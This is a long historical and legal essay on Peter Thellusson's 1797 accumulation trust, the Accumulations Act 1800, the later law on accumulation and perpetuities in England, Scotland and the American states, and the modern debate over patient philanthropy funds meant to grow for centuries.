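# Thellusson's will and the Accumulations Act 1800 as a precedent for limiting perpetual wealth accumulation

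## The will of 1797 and why the courts upheld it

Peter Thellusson (1735–1797), a London merchant and banker, left most of his fortune to people not yet born. His will, signed in April 1796, took effect when he died in July 1797. It directed trustees to let about £600,000 grow at compound interest until every male descendant living at his death had died. His family challenged the will and lost, in the Court of Chancery in 1799 and in the House of Lords in 1805. Between the two judgments, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to stop others from copying him. The Act is an early case of a legislature limiting how long private wealth may compound. The question of such limits now arises for charitable funds meant to grow for centuries, and for wealth that might one day compound under the control of AI.

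### Trusts, accumulation and perpetuities

In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others on terms that the trust's creator sets. The creator is called the settlor, or the testator if the trust comes from a will. Trust property usually earns income, such as rent, dividends or interest. The trustees may pay this income out or accumulate it, which means adding it to the capital. Accumulated income earns further income, so the fund compounds.

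English law before 1800 had no separate limit on accumulation, but it did limit how long a testator could leave the ownership of property undecided. This limit, the rule against perpetuities, goes back to the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682. The rule requires a future interest in property to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the interest was created. That person is called a "life in being", and a child already in the womb counts as one.

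Suppose a widow leaves her savings in trust to pay an income to her son Tom for life, and then to go to Tom's children when they reach 21. Tom is alive when she dies, so he is a life in being. Any child he has will either reach 21 or die within 21 years of Tom's death, plus the length of a pregnancy if the child is born after he dies, so the gift is valid even if Tom has no children yet. A gift of the capital to Tom's grandchildren at 21 would have failed in Thellusson's day because of the mere possibility that a grandchild would be born decades after Tom and everyone else alive at the widow's death had died.

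*The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) gives two usual justifications for the rule. It keeps property on the market, and it restrains dead-hand control, meaning control over property by the wishes of the dead. The length of the period was a compromise that let testators provide for people they might know, and then for the next generation until it came of age, but no further.

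### The merchant and his land

Thellusson came from a Huguenot banking family with houses in Geneva and Paris. He moved to London in 1760 with £12,000 from his father, became a British subject by Act of Parliament that December, and spent the next thirty years in banking, marine insurance and the sugar trade.

Much of this business rested on slavery. *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010) estimates from the Grenada land registers that he lent £53,436 on the island between 1767 and 1791, nearly all of it to planters. When borrowers defaulted, he could end up with a claim on the plantation. The biggest claim was on Bacolet, a sugar estate where a loan of £12,855 in 1772 eventually grew to a debt of £83,286. In 1768 he bought cowrie shells, which served as currency in the slave trade, for the Liverpool slave trader William Davenport. The same year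 he took a three-eighths share of a slave ship, the *Liberty*, to settle a debt. The ship landed 185 enslaved Africans in Barbados the following February.

It is hard to say how much of the fortune came from all this, since no account books survive. English Heritage's *History of Brodsworth Hall* calls it "certainly a substantial part". Seymour and Haggerty are more guarded, because Thellusson seems never to have recovered over £25,000 of the money he lent in Grenada, though he also earned commissions on the sugar. Bacolet passed into his estate, and in 1817 an agent for his representatives still listed 35 enslaved people there. Thellusson wrote in his will that he had earned his money "with industry and honesty".

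In 1791 Thellusson bought the Brodsworth estate in Yorkshire, reportedly for £140,000. Land offered a merchant family a route to political power, because great landowners controlled seats in the unreformed House of Commons and could sell them. Thellusson's foreign birth barred him from sitting there, but his eldest son, Peter Isaac, bought his first seat, at Midhurst in Sussex, from the Earl of Egremont. In November 1796 Peter Isaac was bargaining with the prime minister, William Pitt, for a peerage. His letter stressed that his father had left trade and lived mostly on his country estate, and that Peter Isaac himself was "daily investing my fortune in land". He became Baron Rendlesham in 1806.

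Established families watched this with some alarm. The legal historian Patrick Polden, quoted in the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), describes their fear that a train of bankers and brokers would follow the Thellussons into the peerage. If the bankers' fortunes were also used to keep buying land after their deaths, their estates would in time "dominate the countryside as well".

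### What the will directed

Thellusson provided for his immediate family first. His widow, Ann, got the use of their house in Kent and £2,140 a year. Each of his three daughters got a small income and, on condition of a suitable marriage, £12,000. The three sons got £7,600 each, or about £23,000 each including lifetime advances. He had already handed them the business. He considered this plenty and hoped they would avoid "ostentation, vanity and pompous shew".

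The residue of the estate came to around £600,000. For comparison, Pitt secured a loan of £500,000 for the government from the Bank of England in 1790. Estimates of the whole estate run from £700,000, which Polden thinks realistic, to nearly £1 million, the figure the family disclosed.

The trustees had to take the income from the residue and buy land with it, then take the rents from that land and buy more. They had to carry on until the death of the last survivor among three groups:

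- Thellusson's three sons;
- any grandsons born or conceived in his lifetime;
- any children of those grandsons, or of grandsons who had died before him, provided that they too were born or conceived in his lifetime.

At his death this came to nine people: his three sons and six grandsons, two of whom were twins still in the womb. When the last of them died, the trustees were to split the fund into three equal shares and give one to the eldest male descendant of each son. Short accounts, including Sitkoff's, often mention only one heir instead of three. If no son had a male descendant left by then, the trustees had to sell everything and pay the proceeds to the Crown, towards Pitt's sinking fund for paying off the national debt. The Scottish Law Commission wonders whether Thellusson chose this last resort to make the government and the judges more sympathetic. Nobody knows, and at least one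 other testator of the period also left money towards the debt.

These terms excluded everyone alive in July 1797, including Thellusson's widow, children and grandsons. To take a share, a person had to be a male descendant of one of the sons and outlive all nine of the people whose lives measured the trust. Those nine were all the men and boys of the sons' lines who existed when Thellusson died, so whoever finally took the money had to be someone not yet conceived. Polden, whom Sitkoff quotes, compares the arrangement to "some perverted tontine". In an ordinary tontine, the members pool their money and the survivors profit as the others die. Under Thellusson's will, the nine gained no share by surviving and only delayed the payment to others.

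The will was also carefully drafted. The rule against perpetuities allowed a testator to measure the period by the lives of people who would get nothing from the fund, and Thellusson used the relatives he was passing over. His trust ended when the last of them died, without using the further 21 years the rule allowed.

### The £19 million forecast

The printed report of the 1799 case includes a forecast that did much to frighten the public. If the last of the nine lived another seventy years and the property earned 5 per cent compound interest, it would grow to more than £19 million. The Scottish Law Commission reproduces the passage, which gives this figure as the "lowest computation".

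The arithmetic is easy to check. A sum *P* that earns interest at a rate *r*, with nothing paid out, grows after *n* years to

*P* × (1 + *r*)^*n*

At 5 per cent compound interest, £600,000 grows to about £18.3 million in 70 years (600,000 × 1.05^70, a multiplier of about 30.4). Money at that rate doubles roughly every 14 years, so it doubles almost five times in that period. The law report's slightly higher total requires a starting sum of about £625,000, close to the £627,088 at which the family valued Thellusson's stocks and shares alone.

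Other estimates also circulated. Sitkoff gives a range of £19 million to £38.4 million. The top figure is exactly £600,000 doubled six times, which takes about 85 years at 5 per cent. Some later accounts give a lower estimate of £14 million, which a fund of £600,000 would reach after about 65 years at 5 per cent or 70 years at 4.6 per cent. Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the result. At 3 per cent, the fund would have grown to less than £5 million in 70 years.

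Seventy years was a reasonable guess, given that two of the nine had yet to be born. The weak point was the steady 5 per cent, which made no allowance for legal fees, bad tenants or poor purchases, and the fund never came near any of these totals. But people in 1799 had only the forecast to go on, and £19 million was close to the £20 million loan that a group of London financiers under Sir Francis Baring took on in 1806. A single family would have held the whole £19 million, much of it in land.

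### Lord Loughborough in Chancery, 1799

The family sued nine months after the funeral. If they had the trust set aside, the residue would pass as though Thellusson had made no will, with the land going to Peter Isaac as heir at law and the rest to the surviving family under the ordinary rules. Their counsel coined the phrase "posthumous avarice" for what Thellusson had done, and the phrase remained in use.

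Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, thought the case hard enough to call in three judges from other courts. He gave judgment in April 1799. He found the will "so unkind and so illiberal" that he saw no breach of duty in the family's attempt to set it aside, but he held that it was valid in law. Ownership of the fund would be settled when the last of nine people died, all of whom were alive or in the womb at the testator's death. That was within the perpetuity period, and no rule forbade accumulation during that period. To decide for the family he would have had to invent such a rule, and he said it was not for him "to make a new law". He advised the family to appeal. Within months he introduced in Parliament the bill that became the 1800 Act.

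In 1752 the Scottish Court of Session set aside a similar scheme. John M'Culloch of Barholm had tied up the rents of his estates for sixty years after he and his wife had both died, largely to buy more land for later generations. The court rejected this because the family "might have a great estate, and the heirs in the mean time starve". As the Scottish Law Commission reads the brief report, the judges objected to the scheme's overall effect, which they thought contrary to the public interest, rather than to accumulation itself. Scotland had no rule against perpetuities, so its judges had to ask whether a settlement was rational. English judges could uphold Thellusson's will because it kept within the fixed period that English law allowed.

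### Lord Eldon in the House of Lords, 1805

The Lords decided the appeal on 25 June 1805, almost five years after the Act, which did not apply to Thellusson's will. Some summaries wrongly date the Lords' decision to 1799, the year of Loughborough's judgment.

The family's friends made one last attempt at delay. On 22 June Lord Mulgrave, whose family had married into Thellusson's, asked for the whole case to be argued again. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he pointed out that Loughborough and one of the judges who had advised him had since died, and that new judges had taken office. The Earl of Westmorland added that some thirty new peers had not heard the argument, and that the three judges of 1799 had reached the same answer on conflicting grounds. Both men said delay would do no harm because the fund would go on accumulating in the meantime, and the decision would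 affect no other case since Parliament had already banned such wills for the future.

Lord Eldon, by then Lord Chancellor, disagreed on that last point, saying that a great many other wills depended on the House's decision. He was probably right, since the Scottish Law Commission notes that accumulations like Thellusson's were far from unknown at the time. He also didn't think the law was difficult. He said that all the caution had come from the huge sum at stake, and that no lawyer "with a gown to his back" would have hesitated over the same question in "a case of ten pounds". The House refused the rehearing without a vote.

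Eldon first concluded that Thellusson could lawfully keep the ownership of the fund in suspense until nine people had died. The rule against perpetuities permitted this, even though none of the nine would ever share in the fund. Eldon then concluded that Thellusson could have the income added to the capital for the same period, which he called "most clear law". If a testator may withhold £600,000 from everyone until a certain date, he may also withhold what it earns until then, and the person who eventually takes the fund takes both.

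On this reasoning, income could lawfully compound for as long as ownership could lawfully be postponed. The rule against perpetuities limited only time, so a judge applying it could not treat £19 million differently from £10, and any limit on the growth of a fortune had to come from Parliament.

Three days after the debate on the rehearing, the lord chief baron read out the judges' opinion, which favoured upholding the Chancery decree. Eldon told the peers that he had never had any doubt about the main points of law, and moved to affirm the decree. Hansard records no opposition to the motion.

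## The Act of 1800, the fate of the fund and the repeal of the rule

Lord Loughborough's bill aimed "to prevent the effects of posthumous avarice", the phrase the family's counsel had used against Thellusson. The prevailing feeling in Parliament was that long accumulations were callous and egotistical. Lord Hawkesbury added that one person might come to own "too great a mass of property" and so endanger the state. According to the Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), people feared that such a fortune could compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown.

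Mr Justice Lawrence had already rejected in court the economic argument that accumulation took money out of circulation. He reasoned that the income would keep circulating as the trustees invested it, and he would have worried only if they had locked it up "in an iron chest".

Loughborough also warned the House that clients had already instructed several conveyancers, the lawyers who drafted wills, to prepare ones like Thellusson's. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became law on 28 July 1800. Lord Eldon later complained that it had "come upon me rather by surprise" and said he would have corrected parts of it.

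### What the Act allowed

The Act let a settlor direct the accumulation of income for one of four periods:

- the settlor's own life;
- 21 years from the settlor's death;
- the childhood, up to the age of 21, of anyone alive or in the womb at the settlor's death;
- the childhood of anyone who would have received the income if they had been an adult.

A settlor could use only one of these periods. The first was no use in a will, which takes effect only at death, so in practice a testator had about 21 years. At 5 per cent, £600,000 grows to only about £1.7 million in that time. The Act did not change the rule against perpetuities, so a testator could still leave the ownership of a fund undecided for several lifetimes, but somebody had to receive the income in the meantime.

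Parliament made exceptions for accumulations to pay debts, to provide "portions" (lump sums for children) and to deal with the produce of timber. The exception for portions caused much litigation.

If a settlor directed accumulation for longer than the Act allowed, the income went to whoever would have received it without the direction. In *Griffiths v Vere* (1803) the court softened this further by holding that only the excess was void, so a testator who asked for sixty years still got the period the Act allowed. The whole direction failed only if it also broke the rule against perpetuities. Testators therefore lost little by asking for too long a period, and some continued to do so out of ignorance or stubbornness.

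Thellusson had written in his will that he hoped the legislature would "not in any manner alter my will", and the Act did not alter it. The Act covered future wills, and existing ones only if the testator was still alive and sane on 28 July 1801, four years after Thellusson died.

### What became of the fund

In 1831 Lord Brougham, then Lord Chancellor, mocked the fund's slow growth in the House of Lords, congratulating the Court of Chancery on finding the means "to moderate the rate of accumulation". He said the fund stood at under £500,000 after 33 years of accumulation. Its income had been nearly £20,000 a year at Thellusson's death and was now, he believed, little more than £22,000.

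Charles Thellusson, a grandson and the last survivor of the nine people whose lives set how long the trust lasted, died in 1856. The family then went to court over who should inherit, and in June 1859 the House of Lords decided in favour of the fifth Lord Rendlesham and Charles Sabine Augustus Thellusson. The legal historian George Keeton, whom the Scottish Law Commission quotes, puts the estate at "little more than half a million" by then. Patrick Polden says only that it had not reached one million.

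Keeton blames "the unflagging efforts of the Thellusson family and the legal profession", and the usual short account is that legal costs consumed the money. Polden's estimates let us check this. He counts more than 950 court orders and at least 780 reports, and puts the litigation's total cost at about £150,000. The table shows what £600,000 would have become under various assumptions.

| Assumption | Final value |
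|---|---|
| 70 years at 5 per cent, close to the public forecast | £18.3 million |
| 59 years at 5 per cent | £10.7 million |
| 59 years at 3 per cent | £3.4 million |
| 59 years at 3 per cent, with £150,000 of costs spread evenly | £3.0 million |
| 59 years at 3 per cent, with all £150,000 paid on the first day | £2.6 million |
| Actual outcome | little more than £0.5 million |

Legal costs do not account for most of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The last of the nine died about eleven years sooner than the forecast assumed, and its 5 per cent return was too optimistic. Brougham's figure of nearly £20,000 a year on about £600,000 implies an initial return of about 3.3 per cent, so 3 per cent is a fair rate to test against. The fund still ended about £2.9 million short of what it would have reached at that rate. Legal costs spread evenly over the 59 years, with the growth lost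 on them, explain about £400,000 of this shortfall. Even if the trustees had paid every legal bill on the first day, the costs would explain less than a third of it.

Brougham's figures support the same conclusion. An income of £20,000 a year for 33 years comes to £660,000 before any compounding. If the trustees had put all of it into land at similar yields, the fund's income should at least have doubled by 1831, but it grew by about a tenth. Brougham was speaking from memory in another case, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that most of the income either never reached the fund or went into purchases that lost their value.

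The available figures don't separate the possible causes. Sitkoff points to the fees and commissions that a trust incurs, especially under court supervision, and an outright owner avoids. Chancery made these costs worse because it would not settle a single doubtful point about an estate without taking over the administration of the whole. Landed estates also need repairs and managers. The will obliged the trustees to keep buying land through the wars with France, when it was expensive, so a later fall in prices may have wiped out part of what they had saved.

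Sitkoff takes the outcome as proof that the worry about Thellusson's scheme was misplaced, but it is weaker evidence than that. The fund could buy only land and was in Chancery for its whole existence. A trust with cheap management and a free choice of investments would have kept far more of its income.

### Hillyard v. Miller and the American states

Fear of accumulation persisted after the disappointing results. In 1849 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a will that created a fund to lend money to farmers buying land and to "mechanics", or craftsmen, who needed capital for their trade. The trustees were to lend out the interest as well, indefinitely. If they ever had more income than they could lend, they could build a home for infirm widows and single women in the town of Easton.

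In *Hillyard v. Miller* (1849), Chief Justice Gibson assumed for the sake of argument that the loan fund was a charity, but still struck it down. He reasoned that nothing would leave the fund except the costs of agents and repairs, and that people would always want to borrow, so the trustees could always lend out the interest. The fund would therefore keep growing and "ultimately draw into its vortex all the property in the state". He required "a power in some person to put a stop to piling up capital".

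The trust's defenders replied that the home for widows would return money to the community. Gibson answered that the trustees might never build it, and that if they did, they would pay for it only once, while the income would continue for ever.

Gibson conceded that people would find the inconvenience "too insufferable" and would stop such a trust long before it owned everything. He remarked that Thellusson's will had done little harm except to its eventual heirs. But he thought the possible good of an attached charity could not outweigh the evil of perpetual accumulation. Pennsylvania had no counterpart to the 1800 Act, so he could not limit the trust to 21 years as an English judge would have done. The whole trust failed, and the heir took the property.

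The Pennsylvania fund was more dangerous in principle than Thellusson's because it had no end date. If a fund never ends and never spends, Gibson's conclusion will eventually follow as long as the fund grows even slightly faster than the wealth around it.

Several American states copied the 1800 Act, and New York and a few others passed stricter versions. In the twentieth century, states that kept a statute on accumulations in private trusts usually lengthened the limit to match the perpetuity period. For states without a statute, the leading case became *Gertman v. Burdick* (1941), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the common law allowed accumulation for the same period. Thellusson's will would be valid under either the lengthened statutes or the common-law rule.

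Many states then abolished the perpetuity period itself to attract trust business and its fees. This allowed perpetual trusts, which are private trusts with no legal end date. Sitkoff counted twenty such states in 2005. He and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to states that had abolished the period by 2003, though they couldn't tell how much of it was in perpetual trusts.

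Sitkoff's "lurking" rule, the limit on accumulation, is separate from the rule against perpetuities. Suppose a trustee may pay as much income as she likes to Ann for life, then as much as she likes to Ann's children for their lives, with the capital going to Bob at the end. Everyone's interest becomes certain in time to satisfy the rule against perpetuities. But a child of Ann's born after the trust began might live for eighty years, and the trustee could still be holding back income long after the period for accumulation had ended. A state that abolishes only the rule against perpetuities may therefore leave its perpetual trusts open to challenge if they accumulate income.

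### The English rule before its repeal

In England the statutory limit lasted over two centuries. In 1892 Parliament tightened it for income accumulated solely to buy land, Thellusson's favourite investment. A settlor could now have such income accumulated only during the childhood of the person who would otherwise have received it. The debates contain no explanation for the change, but two leading writers on the subject, Morris and Leach, guessed that the target was "a particularly loathsome manifestation of posthumous vanity".

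Parliament restated the four general periods in the Law of Property Act 1925. In 1964 it added two more, which ran from the date of the trust instead of the settlor's death. One was 21 years, and the other was the childhood of anyone alive on that date.

The courts meanwhile declined to apply the rule to commercial arrangements. In *Bassil v Lister* (1851), a testator had told his trustees to keep paying the premiums on his sons' life insurance. The judge held that this was spending, not accumulation, even though insurance companies accumulate the premiums they receive. In 1957 another judge exempted unit trusts, in which investors pool their money.

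In *Re Dodwell* (1979), the court held that the limit applied only to human settlors, so a trust set up by a company could accumulate income for longer. The Scottish Law Commission and the Ministry of Justice both give this as the law before repeal. The Law Commission for England and Wales thought the distinction hard to defend, since any economic objection to accumulation "would apply as much to accumulations by a corporation". The 1800 Act had dealt only with directions in deeds and wills, so it had never stopped a company from reinvesting its own profits. By 1979 the Act's successor mostly affected families, although Hawkesbury had been worried about great masses of property in private hands.

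The Act also caused awkward problems. By 1962 it had produced about 180 reported cases, more than one a year. In a Scottish case from 1973, a father had asked for income to accumulate until his son turned 22. The son came of age at 21 for this purpose, so the court refused to apply the period that ended then. It used the father's lifetime instead, and estate duty fell due when he died.

The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* abolished the old limits on accumulation for private trusts in England and Wales from 6 April 2010. It does not apply to trusts already running on that date, or to wills signed before it. The Act also replaced the old perpetuity period, for most purposes, with a fixed 125 years, which now limits accumulation too. At 3 per cent a year, a fund grows about fortyfold in that time. Thellusson's trust lasted less than half as long, so an English testator can again create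 a trust like his.

### The limit that still binds English charities

A charitable trust can last for ever, so the 125-year cap would not stop it from accumulating income. Parliament kept a separate limit for charitable trusts in section 14 of the 2009 Act. Where a document places property on trust for charitable purposes, any duty or power to accumulate income from that property ends after 21 years, counted from the first day on which the trustees must or may accumulate it.

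Settlors can instead provide that accumulation will stop when they die, which may be more than 21 years away. If several people create the trust, they can choose the death of one of them, identified by name or by the order in which they die. Section 14 also exempts arrangements made by a court or by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

When the power to accumulate ends, the trustees must use the income as if they had never had that power. For a charity this normally means spending it on the charity's purposes. The limit in section 14 also applies when trustees accumulate only the income from the original fund and pay out whatever the accumulated money earns.

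Section 14 restricts only the accumulation of income. It creates no duty to spend capital and does not mention rises in the value of investments. Trustees may also hold back some income as a reserve against future shortfalls, which the Ministry of Justice's notes distinguish from accumulation. The Scottish Law Commission saw "a strong argument" that the older rule did not apply to a fund invested only in assets that produce no income, such as shares that pay no dividend. If English judges took the same view of section 14, a charity invested this way could keep growing after its 21 years were up.

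### Repeal in Scotland

Scotland's legislation went further. Section 45 of the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* allows a settlor to create a trust of any duration and repeals the limits on accumulation. The Scottish Law Commission had wanted to treat charities differently, but the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* say that the repeal covers them too and that other controls, mainly in charity law, will apply. Existing trusts stay under the old limits unless the settlor expressly provided for a longer accumulation in case the law changed.

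Section 45 may not yet be in force. The *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2024* left it out. In a letter of May 2024, *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024*, the minister in charge, Siobhian Brown, said she wanted to bring the Act into force together with an order on pension trusts. As late as May 2026, the official online text of the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* still labelled another trust provision "Prospective", which suggests that section 45 was not in force either.

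### Should the law limit the dead hand?

The Scottish Law Commission argued against the old rule in its 2010 paper because it found most of the reasons given for the limit out of date.

The Commission argued that private trusts in Scotland were far too small for their accumulated income to distort the economy, and that trustees could now invest much as other people do. The argument about investment is sound, but the argument about size depends on how small trusts were in 2010, and it would no longer hold if trusts came to own a large part of the country's wealth.

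The Commission accepted Sitkoff's argument that a trust can gather a disproportionate share of wealth only if its investments do better than everyone else's, and that this almost never happens. But he overlooks spending. If two owners each earn 4 per cent a year, and one spends all the income while the other spends none, the second will be about fifty times richer after a century, though neither has beaten the market. Sitkoff is more convincing when he says that taxes on income and estates now limit great fortunes more than an obscure rule of property law does. Britain's Finance Act 2006, for example, restricted the tax advantages of accumulation to periods of no more than 18 years. However, taxes can replace the rule only if the legislature keeps taxing trusts.

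The Commission also thought the rule too crude a way to protect living relatives. It gave the example of a grandmother who wants a fund to build up until her severely disabled baby grandson is forty, because he will need a larger income in middle age. The periods the rule allowed gave her no certain way to arrange this, so the rule harmed the kind of person Thellusson's critics wanted to protect.

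The Commission took the argument about dead-hand control most seriously. Lewis Simes, an American law professor, had argued in the 1950s that it is better for the living to control the world's wealth than for the dead to do so. Anthony Ogus, a specialist in the economics of law, pointed out in 1986 that economists could not agree on how much a society ought to save, so nobody could show that accumulations like Thellusson's led to too much saving or that a ban led to too little. The Commission relied instead on a moral judgement, saying that complete freedom for settlors would be "a dereliction of duty". Saving for a child or a particular project is plainly worthwhile, but the Commission found little to justify keeping money from everyone for generations while the trustees drew their pay from it.

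Scottish judges could still set aside a trust for its purpose or effect, as they had M'Culloch's in 1752. In 1907 they overturned a perpetual trust left by a Mr M'Caig, who had built a tower above Oban. His sister, who had brought the challenge, then left a will ordering bronze statues of the whole family for the same tower. The court struck that down in 1915, and one judge called it "a sheer waste of money". The Commission proposed to keep this power for the most extravagant trusts and to give the Court of Session a new power to intervene in a long-running trust after a material change of circumstances.

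Unlike a fixed limit, a power of this kind would spare the grandmother, and it would still catch some schemes like Thellusson's. But a court can act only if somebody brings a case, whereas a fixed limit takes effect on its date even if nobody objects. Thellusson's family spent about six decades in litigation without breaking his trust.

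## Charitable funds meant to grow for centuries

Peter Thellusson withheld his fortune from everyone alive so that a few descendants would one day be very rich. Some philanthropists now want to do something similar for the public good. In patient philanthropy, a donor invests charitable money for decades or centuries to give more, or give better, later. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the case for it in *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) and in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Trammell concludes in the paper that patient philanthropists "should invest most of their resources in most circumstances".

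### The case for waiting

Trammell starts from compound returns. The American stock market has returned over 7 per cent a year after inflation for the past century. At 7 per cent, money doubles about every ten years and grows 868-fold in a hundred.

A donor who earns 7 per cent a year gains nothing by waiting if the cost of helping people rises just as fast. Trammell argues that this cost usually rises more slowly than investments grow, because most people are impatient. They care less about their future welfare than their present welfare, and less about their descendants than themselves, so they will save only if they earn extra for waiting.

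*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example. (RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference", economists' term for this impatience.) Suppose investments return 7 per cent a year, of which 2 points compensate investors for their impatience. The cost of providing a given amount of welfare then rises by only 5 per cent a year. A donor who cares equally about welfare at every date can therefore do about 2 per cent more good by waiting a year, and this gain compounds for as long as other people stay impatient.

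Land prices show that impatient people sell rights to the far future cheaply. By Trammell's figures, a hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys the land and sells such a lease pays about a tenth of the full price for the use of the land from year 100 onwards. If the same relationship held for longer leases, the use of the land from year 200 onwards would cost about 1 per cent of the full price. These prices imply that buyers discount future rents at an annual rate about 2.3 percentage points higher than the growth rate of rents.

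Later donors should also know more. A donor two hundred years ago could not have known to pay for anti-malarial bed nets, since nobody yet understood germs. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected that donors in the 1950s and 1960s already had good options, such as eliminating smallpox or preventing nuclear war. Trammell agreed there were arguments on both sides. He also expects donors to have unusual influence at some future moments, for example if a constitution is being drafted after a third world war. He did not count the Covid-19 pandemic as such a moment, because governments and ordinary donors were already willing to spend on it.

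The strongest practical objection to such funds is that saving lives may become more expensive as poor countries grow richer. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor with $10 billion. Giving the money to the most effective charities now would save at least 1.8 million lives. If invested at 7 per cent for a century, it would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the larger sum would save only about 1.2 million lives.

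Trammell replied that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better than now, not that donors should wait exactly a hundred years, and that this holds until patient donors provide a large share of the money going to the people they want to help. Bouchard also argued that poor people would rather have the money today. Trammell answered that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being "more patient than they prefer". His position is consistent, but it requires a fund to overrule the living people it could help, and critics of Thellusson's will objected to much the same thing.

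### Could one fund come to own everything?

The economist Robin Hanson made similar arguments years before Trammell. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes his calculation that a 2 per cent return over 12,000 years multiplies a sum by 10^100, even after allowing for a 999 in 1,000 chance that it never reaches anyone. Hanson concluded that people who don't invest for the far future can't care much about it.

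Hanson also refers to Thellusson in *Let Us Give To Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He quotes an article that presents Thellusson as an imitator of Benjamin Franklin, and he takes such cases as evidence that the law prevents people from giving to distant generations. The article calls the 1800 Act the "Perpetuities Act" and implies that it followed the end of the litigation in 1859. When Trammell discusses earlier long-term trusts, his examples are Franklin and a New York lawyer named Holdeen, not Thellusson.

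Hanson accepts that patient funds might come to dominate the economy. In *Stubborn Attachments*, a 2018 review of a book by the economist Tyler Cowen, he reasons that investment returns usually exceed economic growth. An organisation that reinvests nearly everything would therefore own a rising share of the world's assets, unless someone taxed or robbed it. Eventually there would be so much capital that returns fell. Hanson thinks this would be mostly good, since low interest rates would make businesses and governments pay more attention to the distant future. But he asks readers whether they would let unaccountable organisations control most housing and jobs.

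In *The magic of compound interest?* (Marginal Revolution, 2011), Cowen points out that returns may not exceed economic growth in the long run, so a trust could become enormous and still be small relative to the economy. Hanson replied that returns have historically been higher than growth.

Even if Hanson is right about that, a fund would take a long time to dominate. If its assets grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the world's wealth, its share would grow about 52-fold in two centuries, as Robert Wiblin calculated in the interview. At that rate, a fund that began with a millionth of the world's wealth would need about 700 years to own nearly all of it, even if its returns never fell.

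Lempel asked Trammell whether a patient group with narrow values could end up controlling much of the world. "I think that is a possibility", he told Wiblin and colleagues, and he called it a risk "from the perspective of someone not sharing the idiosyncratic values in question". He proposed that people of all kinds think about saving too, because those who don't will leave the future to those who do. This is reasonable advice for a donor with a cause to promote, but it doesn't help people who have nothing to save, and it doesn't address whether a legislature should let savers compete for that control.

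### Franklin, Holdeen and Burt

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to apprentices starting in business and let it grow for two hundred years, with a partial payout for public works after the first hundred. Franklin predicted that each fund would reach £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. By 1990 Philadelphia had $2.3 million and Boston $5 million. Trammell attributes part of the shortfall to Boston's low-return investments, but thinks Franklin may still have done more good than he would have by spending the money at once.

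Jonathan Holdeen was more ambitious. Beginning in 1936, he put $2.8 million into trusts meant to last 500 or 1,000 years, for beneficiaries including the Unitarian Church and Hartwick College in New York State. According to Mises Wire, he hoped that one group of trusts would eventually pay for the whole government of Pennsylvania, so that the state could abolish its taxes. He chose Pennsylvania because he thought its law the most favourable, although its Supreme Court had struck down a loan fund meant to grow forever in *Hillyard v. Miller*.

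In 1977, ten years after Holdeen's death, economists testified in a Pennsylvania court about what the trusts would become. One said that they "would absolutely own the world". Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest* reports that the judge let the trusts continue for as long as Holdeen had wanted but ordered them to pay out their income every year. The intended beneficiaries had mostly disliked the original terms because they preferred a few million dollars now to a fortune in the 25th century. In the interview, Trammell instead recalled that the judge had given the money to Holdeen's children, but he called the case "something of a warning sign".

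Wellington Burt's family trust, which was not charitable, held the Michigan lumber baron's money for 92 years before his heirs divided about $100 million. The essayist Gwern Branwen calculates that the original fortune was worth about $400 million after adjusting for inflation, so the trust lost three quarters of its real value, or about 1.5 per cent a year, while the American economy grew rapidly. Commenting on The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011), one reader accused the trustees of robbing the beneficiaries, while another suspected that the loss came from a decline in the family lumber business.

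Franklin's, Burt's and Thellusson's funds all lasted their full terms but grew far less than they could have. A donor planning for centuries therefore has to worry about slow losses under dull or self-interested managers as well as seizure. Poor growth isn't inevitable, though. A hundred-year account that the suffragette Anna Mott set up with $1,000 paid $215,000 to the city of Toledo in 2002, a return of about 5.5 per cent a year before inflation.

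### The dispute over survival

Branwen thinks the case for such funds is "completely non-existent". He answered Hanson's 12,000-year calculation with an estimate that 99 per cent of businesses and organisations die within a century. At that rate, the chance of lasting 12,000 years is 1 in 10^240, which far outweighs Hanson's 10^100. Branwen also thinks investors overestimate returns because they study countries whose markets survived and overlook those, such as Tsarist Russia, where investors lost everything. He suggests that the real return for the twentieth century was about 2 per cent, not 7.

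Trammell's reply gives an example in which conquest or some other disaster wipes out endowments at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year. A fund then has a 61 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving a millennium.

A fund that will probably fail can still have a growing expected value, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, with the failures counted as zero. If a sum *P* earns a return *r* and faces a yearly risk *q* of total loss, its expected value after *n* years is

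*P* × (1 + *r*)^*n* × (1 − *q*)^*n*

The fund's expected value grows as long as the return is even slightly higher than the risk of failure. At a 2 per cent return, £1 becomes about £400 million in a thousand years. The fund has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving that long, so its expected value is more than £2.6 million, all of it from the roughly one case in 150 in which the fund survives.

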